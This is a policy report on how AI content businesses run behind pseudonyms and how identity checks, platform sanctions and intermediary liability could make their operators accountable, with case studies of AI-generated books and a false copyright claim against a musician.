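# Holding pseudonymous operators of AI content businesses accountable

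## How an AI content business works behind a pseudonym

An AI content business makes books, songs, videos, web pages or merchandise in bulk using generative models, which are programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. It earns money from sales, subscriptions or advertising. The operator is the person or firm that decides what the business produces and receives its income. Many operators work under pseudonyms, which are lasting names or accounts that do not publicly identify them. A shopper on Amazon sees an author's name, and a viewer on YouTube sees a channel. One operator may have dozens of either.

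Much of this trade is legal. Accountability becomes a problem when a product copies someone's work, or a false claim gets someone's video removed, and the person harmed can find only a pseudonym. Most proposals rely on intermediaries, the companies an operator must use to produce, publish, sell or get paid. These proposals include identity checks on account holders, vetting of sellers, controls on payments, and rules that would require AI companies to identify their customers. How well any of them could work depends on how the business runs and how much of it each intermediary can see.

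### How much AI content there is

Nobody has a count of AI content businesses, but researchers have estimated how much web content is AI-generated. The broadest estimate comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran two detection programs on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They then corrected for the programs' error rates, which they estimated partly from false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models had written almost nothing online. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages held text that a model had written or revised, and the share was rising by some 8 percentage points a year. That figure includes both sites that exist only to carry advertisements and ordinary business pages, such as a hairdresser's home page edited with a chatbot.

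The picture is clearer for music, because uploads pass through a few services. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the French streaming company receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and at the peak in June 2026 they made up more than half of new uploads. Its software looks for traces, usually inaudible, that music generators leave in the audio. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer detected over 42 million fully AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. These tracks draw only 1 to 3 percent of streams, which must be partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations.

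The best evidence on books covers only self-published novels on Amazon. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 of these novels through an AI-text detector. It flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20 percent of them, and those books took 12.1 percent of the sample's sales in the period around their launch. The sample leaves out titles with practically no sales. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions, reports that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text, so all such figures for books call for caution.

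### From prompt to payout

This section follows one of the romance novels by "Coral Hart." Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* reports that the *New York Times* granted anonymity to the Cape Town writer behind this pseudonym, who sells her books on Amazon without telling buyers that models such as Claude and Grok wrote them.

The chain begins with the model provider, in this case Anthropic, which makes Claude. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports that one of Hart's programs produced a complete novel in about 45 minutes during her video interview with the *Times*. A provider that sells access to a model typically has the customer's email address, payment method and connection data and, for a time, the prompts and the model's responses. It can tell that a customer is generating a novel, but not what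 name will go on the cover or whether anyone will buy the book. If the operator instead runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without an account with the developer, the provider has no record.

Next the operator uploads the file to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, and chooses a pen name. Listing a book costs next to nothing, and no editor has to approve it. Amazon needs the account holder's name, address, tax details and bank account to pay royalties, so it can connect every pen name on the account to that holder, though the public can't. Even Amazon may not be able to connect the pen names to one person if the operator spreads them across accounts that other people opened in their own names.

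Amazon also runs the shop where readers find the book, so it sees sales, borrowing, reviews and complaints. In other media, more companies share these jobs. A song usually reaches a streaming service through a distributor, which delivers recordings for many artists, and the service may know little about the artist beyond what the distributor passes on. For a website, the company that registered the domain name and the one that hosts the pages each hold a customer record.

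The novel's reader pays Amazon, which keeps its share and sends the rest to the operator. On YouTube, the money comes mostly from advertisers, who usually don't know who owns the channels their advertisements run on, but YouTube must know where to send each channel's share. YouTube can also withhold that share. Flynn (2026) reported on 4 December, in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, that the platform is restricting payouts for such music. An independent web shop needs a merchant account with a bank or payment processor to accept cards, so yet another company has the operator's details on record.

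The money ends up in a bank account. Banks must by law identify their customers, so the bank probably holds the best-checked name of anyone in the chain. Its records show who paid and how much, but nothing about the books being sold.

So the real name is usually on record somewhere. Hart's pseudonym is traceable, meaning that some party knows who she is and a court could make that party reveal it. But each company holds only part of the information, and a person with a grievance against one of Hart's pen names could not tell from the outside which other names were hers.

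### Why many small products can make a business

Hart published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names. According to Futurism, none was a big hit, but together they sold around 50,000 copies and earned six figures. That is about 250 copies a title, which would disappoint a novelist who had spent a year on one book. Bill Johns has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and some have never sold a copy, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Johns tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows.

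Suppose a hypothetical operator lists 1,000 books that cost $2 each to make and bring in an average of $30 a year. Most sell nothing, and a few earn several hundred dollars. The operator takes in $30,000, or $28,000 after production costs. If the books are spread over 20 accounts, with 50 books in each, each account averages $1,500 a year, or $125 a month.

Suppose the platform then closes one account, as YouTube has done with some AI-filled channels. Income drops by a twentieth. The operator still has the 50 files, and if a new account and a second upload cost $100 in total, the replacement earns that back in about 24 days. At these prices, closing accounts one by one would make replacements unprofitable only if the platform caught each one within that time. The result changes if the platform can link all 20 accounts or keeps the money it has not yet paid out, or if a new account costs much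 more than $100.

Some operators earn a lot from only a few titles. Among the bylines that Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked, the highest earner took in $1.7 million in gross sales from eight titles with substantial AI text. The owner of such a byline has a lot to lose if a platform closes it. Pen names also hide the size of a business. Even with daily sales data from a major publisher, the researchers had to count each byline as a separate author, so their figures very likely understate how much the busiest producers publish and earn.

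### Four kinds of conduct

People who complain of AI "slop" often mean several things at once, and the law treats them differently.

Low quality alone doesn't make a machine-written book unlawful, and publishing 445 such books doesn't change that. Other authors have the most reason to object because they face more competition, but that competition gives them no claim against the operator.

Undisclosed AI use is more contested. "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine," says Elizabeth Ann West. Her company, Future Fiction Press, publishes only AI-generated novels and, according to The Decoder, puts a disclaimer on their Amazon pages. Hart conceals her AI use under her current pen names. None of the 14,419 novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues examined carried any statement about AI. Buyers may well feel misled, but failing to disclose AI use is not generally an offence, though it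 can break a platform's rules or a labelling law where one applies.

Infringement and imitation have an identifiable victim. Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, discovered in January 2026 that someone had put AI-generated covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile, according to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026). Knockoffs, which are products made to pass for someone else's work or to profit from its reputation, also have a victim. Not all imitation is illegal, since copyright protects particular works but not general style. When it is illegal, the victim has a claim but needs someone to bring it against.

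Fraud means deceiving someone for money, and the content involved may be entirely original. An operator commits streaming fraud by uploading songs and having automated accounts play them. Streaming services pay royalties out of a finite pool, so every payment to a fraudulent operator leaves less for other musicians, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. US prosecutors charged Michael Smith with running such a scheme using AI-generated songs. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. Knowingly making false ownership claims is also fraud.

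A pen name is lawful in itself. Novelists have used them for centuries, and US copyright law expressly protects pseudonymous works. But a pen name makes it harder for a victim of infringement or fraud to get a remedy, because it hides who is responsible.

### Samantha Shokin and Media Nov Records

During the pandemic, Samantha Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko". The song is in the public domain, but Shokin has rights in her recording. She later put it on YouTube, where it got 125,000 views in four years. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, describes what happened next.

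Shokin first came across her own voice in a dance track with more than 4 million views. DJs had bought the recording in a pack of samples from a company called Loopmasters. She contacted the company, which apologised, said it had not known, and granted her royalties on the pack.

In October 2026, YouTube removed Shokin's video after a company called Media Nov Records claimed the copyright, and put a strike, a formal penalty, on her channel. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* requires a claimant to sign with a full legal name and state, under penalty of perjury, that they own the right or act for the owner. The uploader can answer with a counter-notification, and the claimant then has ten business days to show that it has taken legal action, or the video goes back up. But the ten days begin only if YouTube accepts the counter-notification, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled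 a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). YouTube rejected both of Shokin's, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the copyright holder.

That left her dependent on Media Nov, because under YouTube's *Retract a copyright removal request*, only the claimant or its representative can withdraw a request. Shokin emailed but got no answer, and she could not find a working phone line. "I can't get in touch with a human being," she told Gault. Loopmasters wrote on her behalf and got no answer either.

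Media Nov presents itself as a music distributor and advertises automated takedowns and "AI-powered content recognition". It told 404 Media that it runs 500 YouTube channels. According to Novaknown, reporters looked at four and found hundreds of videos on each, looping electronic beats over AI-generated pictures, many with fewer than 100 views. The company says on its website that it dates from 1996, but the Irish company register lists its incorporation date as 10 October 2025. Its two shareholders gave addresses in Turkey, and it shares its registered office in Dublin with at least 2,882 other companies.

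Media Nov had not answered Shokin's email, but it replied to one from a journalist at 404 Media and blamed its spam folder for the earlier silence. It asked Shokin for her original audio files and other proof of ownership, and brought up rights connected with Philip Koutev, a composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Media Nov dropped the request minutes later because, it said, the video had "not generated revenue or received views". It did not give up the rights it claimed, and said it intended to start legal proceedings. YouTube restored the video about a day later. Media Nov never said which work in its catalogue had matched Shokin's.

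Shokin had two disputes over one recording. The first involved dozens of tracks and a significant amount of money, and it ended well because Loopmasters answered her. Her case was stronger in the second, but no one at Media Nov or YouTube would look at her evidence. She could have sued Media Nov, which had an office address in Ireland and shareholders in Turkey, but the cost would have been out of all proportion to a 50-second clip. Media Nov was not strictly anonymous, since it had a register entry and shareholders on record, but this did not get her a reply.

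It also did not settle whether the claim was careless or fraudulent. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer who spoke to 404 Media, imagined a small, understaffed firm whose software files claims automatically, which would make the claim a careless mistake. If someone at Media Nov knew it was false, it was fraud. So far nobody has made the people inside the company say what they knew.

According to figures cited by Novaknown, YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6 percent of the removal requests submitted through its public web form in 2025 to be probable false claims of ownership. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (2024), a study of 135 videos in which creators discuss copyright enforcement on YouTube, describes public complaint as one of their main ways of challenging the platform. Complaining publicly helps creators who can find an audience or a reporter.

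Other victims have had even less information to work with than Shokin. *‘I terminated this channel’*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of reporters who cover organised crime and corruption, describes copyright complaints that the news outlet Monitori received from three accounts, one in the name of Ripu Singh. A reporter posing as a customer who wanted a channel removed wrote to the email address on Singh's complaint and almost immediately got an offer to quote a price. An online directory listed the man's phone number under a different first name, Aditya. He said he did not know who had ultimately commissioned the work.

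## What accountability requires, and why replaceable names weaken it

An operator is accountable when someone can tie a harmful act to them, make them answer for it and impose a sanction. Knowing a name isn't enough, as Samantha Shokin found with Media Nov. Even a sanction that works, such as closing an account, does little to an operator who can take another name.

### Four degrees of identification

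Degrees of identification differ in whether outsiders can link a person's acts to each other, and in who can link those acts to the person. Under anonymity, nobody can do either. If someone slips two unsigned, typed notes under a newspaper's door, the editors can't tell that one person wrote both. A pseudonym lets outsiders link the acts to each other but not to the person. A chess player who registers on a gaming site with a throwaway email address builds a record of wins and rude behavior, but nobody knows whose record it is.

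"Coral Hart" is a traceable pseudonym, because a court could get the real name behind it from Amazon. Public identification lets everyone see the real name, as on a Facebook profile that gives the owner's full name. According to *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a real name on social media exposes more than names used to, because people can use it to look up a mass of permanent information about the person.

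Accountability doesn't require public identification, because a court can learn who Hart is without every reader learning it too. In *Online Masquerade*, Véliz describes the difficulty as wanting desirable speech to carry no repercussions and undesirable speech to carry appropriate ones. Full anonymity shields both kinds of speech from repercussions and public identification exposes both to them, so Véliz turns to pseudonyms as a middle option.

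### The argument in five premises

The case for identifying operators rests on five premises, and each needs certain things to be true.

1. Operators depend on a few intermediaries. This holds only if an operator whom those companies turn away has nowhere comparable to go. It is more plausible for selling than for production. If Anthropic refuses an operator, they can download an open-weight model, but a romance novelist whom Amazon refuses would struggle to find as many readers elsewhere.
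2. An intermediary can tie an account to its real controller. The documents must be genuine, and the person they describe must actually run the account. A straw account, which one person opens in their own name for someone else to control, can pass every document check and still point to the wrong person.
3. Someone can trace harmful output to that account. This is easy on a marketplace, where each listing belongs to an account. It is harder for a model provider, because a finished novel usually carries no sign of whose prompts produced it, and the provider may have deleted its records by the time a victim complains.
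4. Someone can sanction the controller or keep them from returning. A court needs jurisdiction and something to seize. A platform has to recognise the same person when they come back with different papers.
5. The harm prevented exceeds the burden on legitimate users. Harm that merely moves to another service doesn't count as prevented, and the burden falls on everyone who goes through the check, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

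Checking an abusive account prevents harm only if the first four premises all hold for it. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise holds for 80 percent of abusive accounts, independently of the others. All four then hold for only 41 percent. Suppose also that a platform checks a million accounts at $5 each, and that 10,000 of them are abusive and do $1,000 of harm apiece. If the check always worked, it would prevent $10 million of harm for $5 million. At 41 percent, it prevents $4.1 million and isn't worth its cost, even before counting the writers who stop publishing for fear of exposure.

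In practice, failures probably tend to occur together, since an operator careful enough to use straw accounts is also likely to choose a model that keeps no records. That would raise the figure above 41 percent, but the accounts that are missed would belong to the most determined operators, who may do the most harm.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when people can freely abandon a name with a bad reputation. In its model, a large group of players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or defects, which means cheating the other. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, that player gains 2 points and the other loses 1. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more in that round, whatever the other does. After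 each round, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up each name's past actions, but not who is behind it.

Suppose first that nobody can change names. The players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and they defect against anyone who broke them. A player who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round, if still in the game. As long as no more than half the players leave each round, cheating brings no net gain on average, and everyone cooperates.

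This stops working when new names are free. A cheat can take the extra point, drop the name and return as a newcomer, whom everyone treats well. Any punishment then applies to a name that nobody uses. In theory, the players could deter cheats by agreeing to stop cooperating for good after a single defection, but then one mistyped key or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

The convention that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" still works when players can change names. Newcomers cooperate while established players sometimes cheat them, so a new name always starts at a disadvantage. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average player stays for ten rounds. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established players must then cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of rounds to make changing names unprofitable. The average player earns about half a point less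 than the 10 points that full cooperation would bring.

That is a loss of roughly 5 percent, and they prove that no stable arrangement does appreciably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be far enough ahead of newcomers that nobody gains from cheating and starting again, and taking points from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Honest newcomers lose points too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats. On eBay at that time, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship at once to an established buyer. When people went online to trade cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send their card first.

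The model fits AI content businesses only in part. Someone buying a cheap novel has little reason to study the pen name's history, so a new pen name may be at hardly any disadvantage. And a musician whose song an operator copies never chose to deal with that operator, so she can't punish them by withdrawing her business. A platform can put new accounts at a disadvantage, for instance by paying them later, but honest newcomers then wait for their money too.

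One remedy is an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can keep out poor newcomers. Friedman and Resnick give the example of wealthy players who value a dollar a hundredth as much as poor players do. If a dollar is worth 1 point to a poor player, the fee must exceed $100 to outweigh the extra point that a wealthy player gets by cheating, and no poor player would pay $100 to earn 10 points. A bond that players forfeit if they misbehave would cost honest players less, but some authority would have to judge who has misbehaved.

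They prefer a name that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks each person's identity and issues them at most one such name per "arena", such as a single marketplace or a group of support forums. Other participants never learn the person's real identity, and cryptography can hide from the issuer which name belongs to whom. Ordinary replaceable names remain available, but everyone distrusts them, so nobody has a reason to use one. Newcomers with a once-only name no longer have to pay dues, and the poor can take part.

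This still allows an author to have several pen names. A platform could let a novelist publish under 21 names if it kept them all on one account that it could close. It is harder to decide how many sites one name should cover. If one name covers every auction site, a bad reputation follows its holder further, but someone who sells both sex toys and children's toys may not want customers to connect the two businesses. Friedman and Resnick also recognised that someone could get several names by using other people's identities, but they expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. The trade in straw accounts depends on finding people who are willing to lend their identities.

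### One operator posing as many

Once-only names need an issuer that can tell people apart. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, in practice, the members of a system can't do this for one another. A Sybil attack is one party posing as many. Douceur studied networks in which computers share work or data among strangers and rely on those strangers being different from one another. Without an authority to certify identities, a computer can test this only by setting the strangers a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles within a time limit.

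These tests can let extra identities through in several ways. If the weakest honest machine has to be able to pass, a machine with 20 times its power can pass as 20 machines. If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, even a weak machine can take them one after another and collect any number of identities. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a group of cheats large enough to supply the required vouchers can then vouch for any number of invented members. If honest members run their tests at different times, a single weak machine can also present a different identity to each group of them. If there are 1,000 honest members and each admission requires 50 vouchers, the machine can get 20 identities accepted.

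Amazon and YouTube each have a central authority, so they can avoid this result if they use it to establish who people are. A registration fee or a tedious form only tests resources, and a business with the resources of 20 hobbyists can pass that test 20 times. If a platform checks an applicant's face for one account in March and another in June, it must compare the two faces to limit that person to one account. Douceur also warned that when designers rely on someone else's identifiers, such as internet addresses, an unrelated change could make those identifiers plentiful. Platforms that treat each phone number as a person face a similar risk. No issuer covers every service, so even a perfect check at Amazon wouldn't stop an operator from starting again at Spotify.

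### When a new account pays

An operator who can get another name will do so if it makes money. If the books or songs already exist, a new account pays when:

expected income before closure > cost of a replacement identity + (probability of sanction × size of sanction)

The hypothetical business with 1,000 books earned $125 a month per account, so an account that the platform closes after four months brings in $500. If a replacement identity costs $100 and the operator faces a 1 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty, which is an expected penalty of another $100, the operator comes out $300 ahead and opens another account. The table shows how much each term must change, with the others unchanged, before the new account only breaks even.

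| Term | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Time until closure | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| Cost of a replacement identity | $100 | $400 |
| Probability of sanction | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Size of sanction | $10,000 | $40,000 |

A platform can close an account sooner, or withhold its earnings, without knowing who runs it. If the platform holds earnings for three months and keeps any unpaid balance when it closes the account, the operator collects $125 of the $500 and makes a loss. Honest sellers would also have to wait three months for their money.

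If nobody can connect the account to a person, the probability of a penalty is zero, and a $1 million penalty deters no better than a $10,000 one. If a new name also costs only $5, the platform has to close the account in little more than a day to make it unprofitable. Replaceable names weaken accountability by pushing both terms on the right-hand side towards zero, so deterrence depends on how fast the platform finds the abuse.

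Linking an operator's accounts can make opening a new one unprofitable, without any court. Suppose a new account carries a one-in-five chance of exposing the operator's other 19, and exposure would lose the operator two months' income from each, or $4,750 in total. The expected loss is then $950, which is more than the new account earns. The platform needs good evidence that the same person controls all 20 accounts, but it doesn't need that person's legal name.

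Rare hits, by contrast, make operators harder to deter. If one account in 1,000 earns an extra $500,000, average income per account rises from $500 to $1,000, and a replacement identity would have to cost $900 to stop the operator. A platform that based its controls on a typical account's income would make them far too weak.

### Operators who cannot pay

A penalty can fail because nobody catches the wrongdoer or because the wrongdoer has no money. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that scholars had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them. Identification helps with defendants who disappear but not with those who can't pay.

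*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard account of the second problem. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They will therefore take too many risks and too little care. In the condition above, the operator's assets cap the size of any financial sanction. An operator with $5,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of judgment faces an expected penalty of at most $50, however much the court awards. A limited company lowers the cap further if its owners keep little money in it.

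How much care operators take depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took too little care. Suppose an operator with $5,000 can spend $70 on checking a batch of songs for copied material, which cuts the chance of a $100,000 judgment from 2 percent to 1 percent. The check prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth it for society. Under strict liability, it saves the operator only $50 (1 percent of $5,000), so they skip it. If it counts as due care under a negligence rule, it frees them from liability and saves them $100, so they do it. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care from people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. His model concerns accidents, however, and an operator whose whole business is copying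 can't take due care without giving up the business.

Insurance won't solve this problem by itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses they would never have had to pay. The law can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules may improve decisions about risk but may also exclude people with few assets who ought to take part. Entry fees may exclude them too. Prison doesn't depend on wealth, which is one argument for criminal penalties, but a prosecutor has to find the operator first.

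### Making intermediaries answer

If operators can disappear or can't pay, the law can turn to someone who can be found and can pay. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) asks when the law should impose liability on parties who neither committed misconduct nor chiefly profited from it, but might have prevented it. Their main means of preventing it is withholding goods or services (Kraakman 1998, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*).

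Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applies Kraakman's four tests for when gatekeeper liability makes sense to the internet. First, the misconduct must be serious, and workable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, intermediaries must lack enough reason of their own to stop it. Third, they must be able to prevent it reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have. Fourth, the law must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considers the costs to innocent third parties.

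Frauds and infringements by operators who can't be found or can't pay meet the test about penalties. Private incentives vary. Deezer already looks for AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, but a marketplace earns its share on a knockoff just as it does on the original. Reliability is the hardest test to pass. Kraakman says that where misconduct is intentional, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. An operator with an open-weight model has already done so for production. Zittrain observed something similar in file-sharing, where newer programs worked without any central service that a court could shut down.

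Cost depends on what the law requires. Kraakman distinguishes whistleblowers, who report suspicions; bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds; and chaperones, who watch over a client through a long relationship. A bouncer can check an identity document at sign-up. Finding out whether an account's 50 novels copy someone else's requires a chaperone, which may cost more than the seller is worth if the seller brings in only a few dollars a year.

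This is why critics expect liable intermediaries to exclude too many customers. Suppose a platform earns $10 a year from each small seller, and one seller in 500 exposes it to a $10,000 claim. The expected liability is $20 per seller. If the platform can't tell which seller is the bad one, its best option is to drop all 500. The 499 honest sellers lose their income and readers lose their books, but neither loss appears in the platform's accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2012) argued that the threat of liability leads intermediaries to block even legal content, which scholars call collateral censorship. The Laboratorium (2023), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's blog, describes an economic model that produces both collateral censorship and the opposite failure, moderating too little.

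Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, dispute that such chilling effects are inevitable. They argue that many bad actors are judgment-proof, that platforms profit from the activity those actors bring, and that platforms have no financial reason to protect the many victims who are outsiders. They also point out that platforms can now monitor automatically. In the example, a check that costs $2 per seller and catches nine bad sellers in ten cuts the platform's total cost to $4 per seller, so it would keep its small sellers. But if the same check wrongly flags one honest seller in 100, it excludes five or six honest sellers for every bad one. The dispute depends largely on how accurate the checks are and whether a wrongly excluded seller can get back in.

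The form of liability also matters. If a platform has to pay for every harm no matter how careful it was, investigating can hurt it, because what it finds may help a victim prove the case. Kraakman reports this problem from research on companies liable for their employees, and describes a duty to take reasonable monitoring steps as a natural solution. Such a duty also gives a platform less reason to drop every small seller, because it can protect itself by doing the checks. Courts and legislatures can also make liability depend on what an intermediary knew, a central question for payment processors.

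Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls gatekeeper liability difficult if not impossible to justify to sceptical policymakers, because its defenders must show that it adds something to suing wrongdoers directly. He was writing about banks, lawyers and accountants, whose corporate clients are usually easy to find. Suing a pseudonymous operator directly often fails, so the case for holding gatekeepers liable is stronger. Tuch also argues that several gatekeepers may each see too little to suspect anything until they pool what they know, and he suggests giving them a reason to do so. This point applies more closely to pseudonymous operators, since Amazon may see 50 ordinary romance novels on an account while a bank sees royalties from 20 such accounts reaching the same person.

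## Identity verification: what a check proves and where it fails

An intermediary must know which accounts belong to an operator to close them all at once. Many use an identity check to find out. The applicant photographs a passport or driving licence, takes a selfie and gets a result, often within minutes. A good check shows that the document is genuine and that its owner was in front of the camera, but not who will run the account the next day. This is the weakest point in the premise that an intermediary can tie an account to the person who really controls it.

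### What each step establishes

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a detailed standard for these checks, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025). It sets requirements for federal agencies and for companies that check identities on their behalf. Other businesses can adopt them but don't have to.

Suppose a novelist applies to a bookselling platform from her phone, using her driving licence. A typical remote check has four steps.

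| Step | What it establishes | Errors NIST allows |
|---|---|---|
| Document: software looks for security features and signs of tampering | The licence is probably genuine | Accepts up to 10 percent of forgeries and rejects up to 10 percent of genuine documents |
| Selfie: software compares her face with the photo on the licence | She looks like the licence's owner | Matches the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and misses the right one at most once in 100 |
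| Liveness test: software looks for a printed photo, a mask or a replayed video | A living person is at the camera | Accepts fewer than 7 percent of impostors' attempts |
| Database match: the checker compares her details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them | A person with these details exists | No set rate |

Each step can catch fraud that the others miss. A thief with a stolen licence passes the document check and the database match, but should fail the selfie comparison. A forger who puts their own face on a licence for an invented person passes the selfie comparison, but the database should have no record of that person. Someone who holds up a photograph of the licence's real owner may pass the selfie comparison, but the liveness test is meant to stop them.

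Few applicants are forgers, so software that only just meets the standard for checking documents rejects many more honest people than forgers. If 100 of 10,000 applicants use forged licences, the software stops 90 of them but also rejects 990 of the 9,900 applicants with genuine licences. NIST therefore requires checkers to give people a way to resolve problems with fraud checks, which takes staff time.

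NIST sorts identity checks into three identity assurance levels. Level 1 requires one piece of evidence and is meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as bots opening accounts with stolen data. Level 2 requires either two pieces of evidence or one very strong piece containing data that the issuer has digitally signed. It is also meant to stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents. Level 3 requires the applicant to meet a trained agent in person and give a biometric sample, such as a face image or fingerprint.

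At the first two levels, an applicant may be able to enter a code sent to a phone number or address on record instead of taking a selfie. So a "verified" badge on a seller's account means little unless the platform discloses what it checked. Level 3 gives the most confidence, but few people would travel to an office to sell a novel that might earn them $30 a year.

### Forged documents and synthetic faces

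Generative models can now produce convincing images of documents and faces. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds forged images or video into the connection between the camera and the checker's software instead of holding them up to the camera. Temoshok and colleagues regard every type of remote check, including video calls with a trained agent, as vulnerable to this in some way. Liveness tests make the attack harder, because the forged video must also look like a living person responding to the test, but they don't stop every attack. NIST also requires checkers to look for signs of a simulated camera and to analyse the images for manipulation.

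Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose a forger has a 10 percent chance of passing the document step and a 7 percent chance of passing the liveness test, and the results are independent. A single attempt works 0.7 percent of the time, but 100 attempts give about an even chance of getting at least one account. A checker can prevent this by noticing that all 100 attempts came from one device, and NIST recommends identifying devices for this reason.

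NIST's error rates are limits that products must meet in tests. They don't measure how often real attackers succeed. A good product may make far fewer errors than the limit allows, but a new kind of forgery may fool it much more often than the forgeries used in the test.

### The right person and the wrong controller

An identity check can fail even when nobody forges anything. Suppose a student called Maya opens a bookselling account with her own passport and face, then sells an operator the password for $100. The passport is real and belongs to her, but the operator decides what this straw account sells. A stricter check wouldn't help, because Maya would also pass a level 3 check, which an agent carries out in person.

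NIST's table of threats covers people who are deceived into letting an attacker use their identity, but it has no entry for people who lend their identity willingly. An attacker might, for example, pose as an employer and ask a job applicant for identity documents. The safeguards include training staff to recognise distress and sending a notice to the person's address on record. The notice might alert Maya if someone had tricked her, but she would learn nothing new from it if she had agreed to the deal.

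To find straw accounts, a platform has to look at how people use accounts after the check. Twenty accounts with 20 different owners may be used from one laptop or send their earnings to one bank account. The platform can also ask for a new selfie before each payout. That forces the operator to keep Maya available and probably to keep paying her, though it also makes honest sellers repeat the check.

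Searching for duplicate faces can catch an operator who uses one face for 20 accounts, or someone who sells the use of their face twice, but not an operator who recruits 20 different people. NIST allows a checker to compare each new face with every face on file, as long as no more than 1 search in 1,000 picks out the wrong person and an employee reviews any match before the checker turns someone away. At that error rate, a million applicants could produce 1,000 false matches to review.

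Still, a straw account leaves a lead that a forged one doesn't. Maya has a real name and address, and she may know who paid her. If she is legally responsible for what is sold through the account, she also has a reason to refuse the $100 or to identify the operator later. This works less well if a middleman recruited her, because she may know only the middleman.

### What a replacement identity costs

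In the earlier break-even example, a replacement identity had to cost $400 to deter the operator. The cheapest checks cost far less to pass. Many services ask only for a phone number that can receive a code, and vendors sell access to such numbers. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers published in December 2025, put the average price of passing a text-message check at $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan.

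Those prices are for passing a text-message check. An account that requires a document and a live face should cost far more, because the vendor must either defeat the check or pay someone to take it. But even a large increase may not deter an operator. If a platform replaces a phone check with a document check and the price of an identity rises from 26 cents to $100, the operator still makes money on the new account.

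The price per account also depends on how often someone can reuse an identity. If Maya's passport works at five services that don't share information, the operator's $100 comes to $20 an account.

### When the account holder is a company

An operator can also hold the account through a company. This may be a shell company, which has no substantial business of its own but can hold assets and bank accounts. The intermediary then has to find the beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The owner named on the company's paperwork may be a nominee, the corporate equivalent of a straw. NIST's guidelines don't cover finding a beneficial owner, because they apply only to natural persons.

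International rules require firms that set up companies to identify their customers. In an experiment called *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms comply. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and emailed firms around the world to ask for a company. Each consultant wanted to limit liability, reduce taxes and keep their affairs confidential, and asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details, so some emails seemed to come from low-risk customers and others from likely money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

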